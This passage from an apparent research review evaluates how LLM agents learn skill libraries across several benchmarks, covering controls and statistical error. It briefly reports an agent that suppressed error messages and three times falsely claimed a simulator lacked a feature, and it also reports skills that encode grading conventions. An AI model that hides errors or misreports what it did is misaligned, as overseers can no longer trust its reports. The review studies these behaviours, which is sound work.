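For each task, the agent sees the instructions and a list of its skills, does the work, and reads its score and the grader's comments. It may then write new skills or revise old ones. In the baseline, the harness erases the agent's history and library before every task.

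Across all tasks, working in sequence helped in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and domain, and the average score rose by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. Counting only tasks where the agent gave a valid answer in both settings, it helped in 14. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7.

An agent that works through tasks in sequence has both a skill library and its earlier context, including the feedback. To separate their effects, Guan and colleagues ran two of the models on three domains with the same context and feedback but did not let them write skills. These are the scores on all 100 tasks.

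| Model and domain | Each task alone | Context and feedback | Context, feedback and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, law | 0.585 | 0.615 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, finance | 0.435 | 0.482 | 0.495 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, healthcare | 0.379 | 0.655 | 0.614 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, law | 0.556 | 0.608 | 0.595 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, finance | 0.414 | 0.398 | 0.442 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, healthcare | 0.422 | 0.658 | 0.631 |
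| Average | 0.465 | 0.569 | 0.568 |

On average, the library added nothing to what the agent already gained from its context. The library may still have contained useful information that was also in the context. A library is most useful when the context is no longer available, for instance in a new session or for another agent. The experiment doesn't measure this benefit, because no agent in it keeps its library but loses its context.

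Agents can also retrieve parts of past attempts instead of keeping the full context. Guan and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 in healthcare, where it scored 0.574, compared with 0.422 for working on each task separately, 0.631 with a skill library and 0.658 with full context. The skill library beat retrieval here, whereas retrieved records beat skills in SkillEvolBench, but this result covers only one model in one domain.

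GPT-4o wrote 384 skills across the five domains and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205, but GPT-4o used its skills less often. GPT-4.1-mini, which graded the skills without any information on how well they worked, gave GPT-4o's an average of 5.68 and GPT-5.3-Codex's an average of 7.94.

### Learning the task or learning the answer format

Skills seemed to help on questions whose answers had to match exactly. On these questions, agents with a library did better than agents with only context and feedback in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth, but the differences were small. In law and healthcare, the two models together answered 127 of 136 such questions correctly with a library and 122 without one. On open-ended questions, which a model grades using a list of criteria, the agents without a library did better in five of the six comparisons. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills help an agent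 follow a fixed procedure but can tie it too closely to earlier answers when the task is open-ended.

Much of the gain from working in sequence may come from learning how to present an answer. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex answered 9 of the 28 exact-match questions correctly when it worked on each task alone, and 24 when it worked in sequence, with or without a library. The 15 additional correct answers account for almost two thirds of its total healthcare gain. It is unlikely to have learned that much medicine from the feedback. The questions were not too hard for a strong model, since Claude Opus 4.7 answered 21 correctly when it worked on each task alone. GPT-5.3-Codex probably lost many points at first because its answers had the wrong form.

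The skills also contain advice about grading. GPT-5.3-Codex named one after TAT-QA, the dataset that supplied some of the finance questions. This skill covers how to separate two values in an answer and when to choose the figure likely to be marked correct. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a skill for medical questions that specifies where to save the output file and notes that a model may grade the answer against several criteria. Both skills also contain advice that would be useful elsewhere, such as checking whether a table is in thousands or millions.

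Learning what a client wants is part of many jobs, so this kind of adaptation has some value, but it transfers only to tasks with the same conventions. A fairer baseline would give the agent the expected format before each task and still erase its history. Any gain over that baseline would be a better measure of improved problem-solving.

### EvoClawBench: writing a skill and trying the same task again

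*EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether skills help an agent when it repeats the same task. Agents attempted 100 office, data and programming tasks, each made up of several similar problems. After each task, the agent read a summary of its attempt, including its grade and the grading criteria, and wrote skills. It then attempted the same task in a new session with only those skills. The table gives average scores in nanobot, one of the two harnesses.

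| Model | No skills | Skills from the first attempt | Skills created |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 96.2% | 100 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 91.0% | 94.5% | 99 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.7% | 89.8% | 82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.8% | 1.0% | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.5% | 54.3% | 39 |

DeepSeek wrote no skills, so we can learn little about them from its collapse. Its second attempt should have gone about as well as an ordinary one, so something else in the process must have failed. The same thing happened to DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 in the other harness, OpenClaw. Peng and colleagues attribute most of the losses in their results to poorly fitting skills, but that can't explain these three cases.

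The other four models in the table gained only 0.6 points on average, even though the skills' author had seen the grading criteria for the same task. GPT-5.4 had almost no room to improve, but Qwen3.6-Plus had plenty and did slightly worse.

A small control experiment shows why such results need caution. On four tasks, agents scored 54.2% without skills, 58.3% with skills written before the attempt, and 74.1% with an empty skill file. Peng and colleagues don't conclude that empty files are useful, since each condition had a single run. But because an empty file can appear to add 20 points, a four-point gain in a single run is not evidence that real skills help.

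The skills didn't save money either. On 12 tasks with GPT-5.4 mini in OpenClaw, attempting the tasks, writing skills and trying again cost $4.13 in total, compared with $1.26 for one ordinary attempt at each task. Attempts with skills were no cheaper than attempts without them, so reusing the skills would never recover the cost of writing them. Attempts with skills were faster, and Peng and colleagues estimate that the time saved would make up for the extra time after nine uses.

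### SimSkill: eighty hours with one simulator

The most encouraging result comes from a much narrower setting. In *SimSkill*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that teaches itself to use SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. One model call proposes a task that the agent's library doesn't yet cover. Another writes and runs the scripts, and a third checks the result and can send it back for up to two more attempts. The agent then updates its library, even after a failure if it has learned something.

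The agent ran for about 80 hours, mainly using Claude Opus 5. It began with 5 skills and 10 pages of notes and finished with 150 skills and 153 pages. The skills are instructions, often with scripts, and the pages record facts about traffic and the simulator, SUMO. In one task, the agent claimed three times that SUMO lacked a feature needed to simulate bicycle sharing. The checker rejected each claim and traced one to faulty routes whose error messages the agent had suppressed. The agent saved a page on what SUMO can and cannot do for bicycle sharing, but no skill.

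Liu and colleagues then froze the library, gave it to three other models and tested them on two sets of 40 tasks, one easier and one harder. One of the easier tasks is to time three traffic lights so that cars meet a series of greens. One of the harder tasks is to estimate how a bypass would change traffic and housing in a small town over ten years. The table gives the number of tasks solved by SimSkill and by plain Claude Code, which is a general coding harness.

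| Model | Easier set, plain | Easier set, SimSkill | Harder set, plain | Harder set, SimSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34 | 38 | 19 | 27 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 13 | 23 | 0 | 2 |

The third model, GLM-5.2, solved one fewer task on the easier set with SimSkill than without it, and the same number on the harder set. Its median cost on the easier set fell by about 31% and its median time by about 52%. The other two models cost more per task on that set with SimSkill.

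The largest gain, 25 percentage points for Qwen3.7-Max, comes partly from SimSkill's checker and retries, which plain Claude Code lacks. On the easier set, Liu and colleagues separated the effect of the library from the effect of the checker and retries.

| Version | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Claude Code | 34 | 13 |
| Checker and retries, no library | 34 | 16 |
| The same, plus pages | 35 | 19 |
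| The same, plus skills | 37 | 20 |
| The same, plus both | 38 | 23 |

The library therefore accounts for seven of Qwen's ten additional tasks and all four of DeepSeek's. With only 40 tasks, a difference of seven could be due to chance. The harder set has no such breakdown, so the checker and retries may have contributed to DeepSeek's gain of eight tasks there.

Claude Opus 5 wrote most of the library and also judged the results, so it might favour solutions that follow its own methods. However, it reran the simulations instead of relying on the agents' reports. GLM-5.2 also graded the harder set for the other two models and gave SimSkill a higher average score for both.

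The test tasks range from new instances of tasks the agent had practised to new types of task, always in the same environment and with a new model. For example, the library has a skill for giving buses priority at traffic lights, and one of the easier tasks is to do this in a particular network. For the bypass task, the agent retrieved eight skills and two pages, none of which covered the whole problem.

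### Code, a simulator or a narrow subject

SimSkill's library helped two models on new tasks, but in the other benchmarks, skills learned from experience helped little or not at all on average. The settings differ in several ways at once.

| | SkillEvolBench | ContinualSkillBench | SimSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Three tasks per procedure | Up to 99 earlier tasks in the domain | About 80 hours with one program |
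| Feedback | Test results | Scores and comments | A model that checks the simulations |
| Who wrote the skills | The model that used them | The model that used them | Mainly a different model, Claude Opus 5 |

Executable code is probably not the main reason. SimSkill's pages, which contain knowledge rather than procedures to run, helped Qwen almost as much as the skills did. In SkillEvolBench, requiring the model to add scripts or other files to its skills did not raise the average.

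SimSkill's simulator and SkillEvolBench's tests both give clear feedback, though SimSkill's checker is a language model, which can make mistakes that a fixed test would not. The simulator's advantage may be that the agent can use it to answer its own questions by changing one setting, running the traffic again and seeing what happens. An agent in SkillEvolBench attempts each learning task once and has to guess which parts of the attempt will be useful later.

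SimSkill's narrow subject seems a better explanation. Every SimSkill test uses the same program, so a fact about that program can help with many tasks. Such facts are also less likely to be familiar to the model. Fetching every page of results and handling missing values are standard programming topics, so a skill that explains them may add little to what the model would do anyway. This fits Guo and colleagues' results on expert skills.

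However, SimSkill's library may also have helped because a strong model wrote it for others. Claude Opus 5 could have passed on knowledge it had before it ran the simulator, as GPT-4 did when it wrote tools for GPT-3.5. One could test how much Opus 5 learned from the simulator by having it write a library of the same size without running anything. One could also have DeepSeek build its own library over 80 hours. If that library helped DeepSeek as much as Opus 5's did, practice in the simulator would matter more than which model wrote the library.

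SimSkill also lacks the control that changed the conclusions from the other two benchmarks. It stores a full record of every attempt, but the agents don't normally see these records during a task. Giving them the most relevant records in place of skills and pages would show whether 80 hours of experience needs summarising. The agent could read only a small share of so many records, so a summary may have an advantage that it didn't have after three tasks.

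## How the cases compare and what a sound test requires

SimSkill lacks one important control, and most of the other experiments lack several. A control repeats the experiment with one part removed or replaced, to see whether the result holds. The table pairs each main case with the most informative control that the original paper or its critics ran. The last column gives the score with learned actions, then the control's score.

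| Case | Base actions | Learned action | Feedback | Strongest control | Farthest transfer distance | Result against the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Minecraft commands | JavaScript function | Game messages, GPT-4 critic | No library | New task type, at most | 12 vs 11 of 12 attempts, in fewer iterations |
| LearnAct | Household and puzzle commands | Python function | Errors in practice runs | First drafts without repair | New instance, new model | 72.2% vs 60.2% |
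| LATM | Writing an answer | Python function | Solved examples | GPT-4's reasoning as text | New instance, new model | 79.7% vs 36.8% (ordering problems) |
| TroVE | Python | Python function | Vote among programs | Equal number of samples | New task type | 25% vs 24% |
| LEGO-Prover | Writing Isabelle proofs | Proved lemma | Isabelle | Equal cost | New task type | 17.5% vs 35.9% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| DynaSaur | Python, supplied tools | Python function | Output and errors | New functions, none stored | New task type | 69 vs 64 of 165 |
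| Live-SWE-agent | Shell | Script for one task | Output and errors | Shell only | Same task | 75.4% vs 70.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| SkillCraft | Supplied tools | Script | Output and errors | Throwaway scripts | New instance, new model | 43 vs 46 of 48 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| ASI | Browser actions | Python function | Rerun judged by a model | Same routines as text | New environment | 75 vs 73 of 187 |
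| SkillWeaver | Browser actions | Python function | Practice judged by a model | No library, newer model | New model | 59.7% vs 59.7% (GPT-5) |
| SAGE | Calls to app operations | Python function | Program, reward for reuse | Library emptied after training | New instance | 60.7% vs 54.8% of scenarios |
| SkillRL | Household and shop commands | Written advice | Task outcomes read by o3 | Training without skills | New instance | 89.9% vs 77.6% |
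| SkillLearnBench | Shell and files | Skill file | The model's own attempts | Human-written skills | New instance | 31.1% vs 74.5% |
| SkillEvolBench | Shell and files | Skill file | Test results | Records of past attempts | New task type | 35.1% vs 37.6% |
| ContinualSkillBench | Shell and files | Skill file | Scores and comments | Context kept, no library | New task type | 0.568 vs 0.569 |
| SimSkill | Scripts for a simulator | Skill files and pages | Model that checks simulations | Checker and retries, no library | New task type, new model | 38 vs 34 and 23 vs 16 of 40 |

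The last two columns often come from different experiments. For example, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues tested ASI's functions on unfamiliar websites but compared code with text only on the shopping site where the agent had learned.

### Patterns across the cases

Li grades the evidence for seven patterns in this literature, from A for several controlled ablations to D for systems that only share a design. The best supported pattern, graded A/B, is that libraries that check new entries do better than libraries that accept anything. The web experiments and CoEvoSkills, a system that writes skill files, both fit this pattern. Without its verifier, CoEvoSkills' pass rate on SkillsBench fell from 71.1% to 41.1%.

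These cases don't show that a program is a better judge than a model, because none of those in the table swaps one for the other while keeping everything else the same. Isabelle never accepts a false lemma, yet LEGO-Prover filled its library with lemmas that were almost never used in a second proof, since a correctness check doesn't measure whether a lemma will be needed again. The surveys also classify the judges differently. Li classes CoEvoSkills' verifier as a model acting as judge but lists Voyager's check as a unit test. Jiang and colleagues list Voyager's check as self-verification, which is more accurate because a GPT-4 call made the decision.

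The table better supports the idea that learned actions help most when tasks are narrow. LearnAct, LATM and SkillRL gained clearly on new instances of task types they had practised, and SimSkill worked with a single program. TroVE, LEGO-Prover and ContinualSkillBench had more varied tasks and showed little or no gain. SkillEvolBench is an exception, because its skills didn't help even though the tasks in each family share a procedure. But a narrow set of tasks also makes the test more similar to the practice. The gains may come from a library that is easier to learn or from a test that is easier to pass, and we can't tell which from these cases.

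Neither code nor text has a general advantage in success rates. Code did far better in LATM, where the function searched through possible orderings, which language models do badly in words. On websites, where most routines are short sequences of clicks, strong models succeeded about equally often with either form.

LearnAct's three or four functions helped and LEGO-Prover's 22,532 lemmas didn't, but library size may not be the reason, because the systems also differ in model, task and feedback. Experiments that vary only the library are more informative. In one described by Li, a model picked the right skill from a flat list 92% of the time with 64 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. This experiment didn't measure whether the model completed tasks. In another, AutoRefine was run on travel planning without pruning or merging its library. The library grew to 4.5 times the size, the measured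 rate of use fell from 0.71 to 0.08, and the pass rate fell from 35.6% to 31.1%. Both results suggest that clutter does harm, but they don't establish that small libraries are better.

Comparing scores from different papers can't replace such experiments, partly because benchmarks change. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) used 87 SkillsBench tasks. Only 79 of them were among the 86 in SkillRevise's experiments, and some of those 79 had new instructions, skills or environments. CoEvoSkills' score of 71.1% therefore doesn't show that its skills are better than the human-written ones that scored 50.5% in *SkillsBench*.

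### Which control answers which explanation

Each control tests one rival explanation and leaves others open.

| Control | Rival explanation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No library | The agent could already do the tasks | Which part of the system helped |
| Equal compute | Extra attempts raised the score | Whether any item served a second task |
| Raw trajectories | The experience helped, but writing skills from it did not | Whether the agent failed to find the right skill |
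| Retained context | The agent remembered feedback, such as the expected answer format | Whether the library would help in a new session |
| Human-written skills | No skill could help on these tasks | Whether the model's skills came from experience |
| Library removed after learning | The gain is in the model's weights | Whether the library helped during training |

Testing human-written skills helps guard against a false negative. In SkillLearnBench they helped a great deal, so the tasks clearly left room for good skills to help. In SkillEvolBench the deliberately incomplete human-written skills didn't help either when nobody revised them, so its poor results for learned skills are harder to blame on the learning alone.

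Another control is to have the model write a skill before any attempt, as in SkillsBench. When Lei and colleagues tested this, agents with skills written only from a short description of each task family solved 32.1% of the tests. Agents with skills written from experience and revised after failures had the same average, so practice and test feedback added nothing measurable in that condition.

Another useful check is to compare a condition with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. For a skill library, this means running the agent twice without a library and comparing the results. EvoClawBench's empty skill file was in effect such a test.

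### Reuse without benefit

TroVE's results made clear that accuracy alone can't show reuse, but a test also can't establish a benefit from reuse alone. On SkillFlow-Bench, a benchmark of 166 tasks that Li discusses, Kimi K2.5 used skills at a rate of 67% and solved one more task than it did without them. With skills, GPT-5.3 Codex solved ten fewer tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 more.

Comparing the runs in which an agent used a skill with the runs in which it didn't can mislead, because the agent decides when to use the skill and may do so mainly on tasks it would have solved anyway. A fairer test runs the same tasks with and without the skill. Let r be the number of tasks the agent solves only with the skill (repairs), and h the number it solves only without it (harm). The benefit is r − h. A skill used on 50 tasks with six repairs and six cases of harm therefore has no net benefit,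 despite being reused often. Li reports that a system called SkillGen already selects its skills by this net effect.

### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks an agent might face, and another sample would give another score. If an agent solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A difference of two standard errors or more arises by chance about 5% of the time. The standard error of the difference between two separate averages is about 1.4 times that of either one, because it combines the errors of both.

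| Score and number of tasks | One task | Standard error | Gain equal to two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of 30 | 3.3 pp | 9 pp | 25 pp |
| 35% of 90 | 1.1 pp | 5 pp | 14 pp |
| 72% of 134 | 0.7 pp | 4 pp | 11 pp |

The first two rows match SkillEvolBench, which has 90 tests in three groups of 30, and the third matches ALFWorld. Most of the gains in the comparison table are smaller than the required gains in the last column.

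Researchers can do better without adding tasks if both versions of the agent attempt the same ones. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting differences question by question. Hard tasks are hard for both versions, and this shared difficulty cancels out. For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, the error of the difference depends on r and h:

SE = √(r + h − (r − h)²/n) / n

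Suppose an agent solves 32 of 90 tasks without a library and 41 with it, a gain of 10 points. If we compare the two averages as separate samples, the standard error is 7.3 points, so the gain could easily be luck. Comparing the results task by task can be more precise. If the library let the agent solve 12 tasks it had failed and made it fail 3 it had solved, the paired standard error is only 4.2 points, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 4% of the time. Separate averages would need about three times as many tasks to reach the same precision. But if those counts were 26 and 17, the averages would be the same and the paired standard error would be 7.2 points, so pairing would add almost no precision. Readers can't distinguish these cases when a paper reports only averages.

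Running the same tasks once with the library and once without can't reliably detect small gains. Even if no task fails because of the library, it must fix at least six that failed without it for the gain to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That is a gain of 20 percentage points on 30 tasks, 6.7 on 90 and 4.5 on 134.

Results for subgroups often fall below this limit. With a human-written skill revised after every learning task, GPT-5.4 solved six more of SkillEvolBench's 90 tests: five more tests with tempting shortcuts, two more that involve combinations and one fewer in a changed context. Lei and colleagues take the drop in the last group as a sign that the model fails to notice when it needs a skill, but the drop is only one task.

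GPT-5.4's 6.7-point gain was also the largest among ten models. If a library had no effect on any of them and the paired standard error were 5 points, the largest of ten independent gains would still average nearly 8 points. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, argues for both pairing results and correcting for the number of comparisons.

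Repeating each task reduces uncertainty less than the formula suggests. Thirty tasks attempted three times each give 90 results, for which the formula gives a standard error of 5 percentage points at a score of 40%. If the agent always solves the same tasks and always fails the others, the repeats add no information and the true standard error is still 9 points. According to *evalci* (2026), standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times the usual ones. Repeating the tests also does not remove the effect of chance on what the agent learns, which remains when only one model is trained, as in SAGE.

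*SkillEvoReg* (2026) presents a second round of learning on SkillEvolBench as an example of overfitting. The skill library grew from 30,828 to 36,921 tokens, while success on unseen tests fell from 31.67% to 29.44%. With the paper's method for restraining updates, success was 33.33%. The smallest number of attempts that gives all three percentages is 180, with 57, 53 and 60 successes respectively. With that many attempts, the differences between the averages have a standard error of about 5 points, so they are too small to show whether the library's growth reduced success or the restraint improved it.

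### How the choice of tasks shapes the answer

Suppose a share q of the test tasks needs something the agent could have learned earlier, and the library raises success on those tasks by g points. The average gain is then q × g, so it depends on the choice of test tasks as well as on the library. If a library raises success by 30 points where it applies, but applies to only one task in ten, the average gain is 3 points, which is too small to detect with 134 tasks. The same library adds the full 30 points if every task repeats the learned procedure.

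When test tasks are nearly identical to the ones the library was built from, a poor library can look good, because even a function with a hard-coded menu name or column number will work on all of them. Testing on tasks that differ from the originals by varying amounts would reveal this, as would giving the agent a library of similar length built from unrelated tasks. If the unrelated library helps as much, the benefit comes from general advice rather than learned procedures.

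The gain from skills also depends on the kind of work. Jiang and colleagues report that in an earlier version of *SkillsBench*, human-written skills added 51.9 points in healthcare and 4.5 in software engineering. A benchmark with equal numbers of tasks from these two fields would show a gain of 28 points, and one with nine software tasks for every healthcare task would show 9. Li reports that 39 of the 49 public skills tested in SWE-Skills-Bench, which has only software tasks, brought no improvement. Zhong and colleagues say that learned skills help with clear, repeatable workflows and can do harm on open-ended tasks.

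Tasks that agents almost always fail can hardly separate a good skill library from a bad one. In SkillEvolBench, average success on the tests varied by 42.1 points between kinds of work, but by only 5.4 between the conditions the benchmark was built to compare. No condition solved any of the combination tests in email and calendar work, and on average agents solved only 4.5% of those in data processing. Together, these made up a third of the combination tests.

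Researchers could estimate q before running any agent, but it is hard to measure. Guan and colleagues measured how much the skills needed for a task overlapped with those in the five tasks before it. Using a model to match skills, they found an overlap of 25.7%, compared with 20.4% when they shuffled the tasks, so their ordering added only about five points. They also matched skills with a second method. Of all the pairs that either method matched, both matched only 18%.

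### Proposed standards and their conflicts

Li proposes that papers follow a library over time instead of reporting one final score. Papers would report success, number of skills and retrieval quality at several points, count how often the agent adds, revises, merges and deletes skills, test the library after the tasks change, and test it with maintenance switched off. Li calls these four elements sufficient. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues would disagree, because they require measuring accuracy at an equal budget and measuring reuse directly. Li's elements don't include an equal-budget baseline, so a library could look good on all of them because the agent used a larger budget for each task.

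Jiang and colleagues want programs to judge a skill by whether it achieves the intended outcome, not by how it does so. Lei and colleagues' verifiers also inspect the agent's steps for hard-coded constants, skipped checks and suppressed errors. Someone deciding whether to use a skill can rely on outcomes alone, provided the tests vary enough for a hard-coded constant to fail. But outcomes alone can't show whether an agent learned something, because the same outcome can come from a reused function, a new one or a lucky retry.

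Meeting one of these standards also leaves less money for the others. With 900 attempts at a success rate of 35%, a test of one frozen library has a standard error of 1.6 points, if the attempts are independent. Spreading the attempts over ten stages of the library's growth leaves 90 per stage and raises the standard error to 5 points at each. To detect gains as small as most of those in the comparison table, the money is better spent on a paired test of the finished library at equal compute, repeated with several libraries that the agent learned separately.
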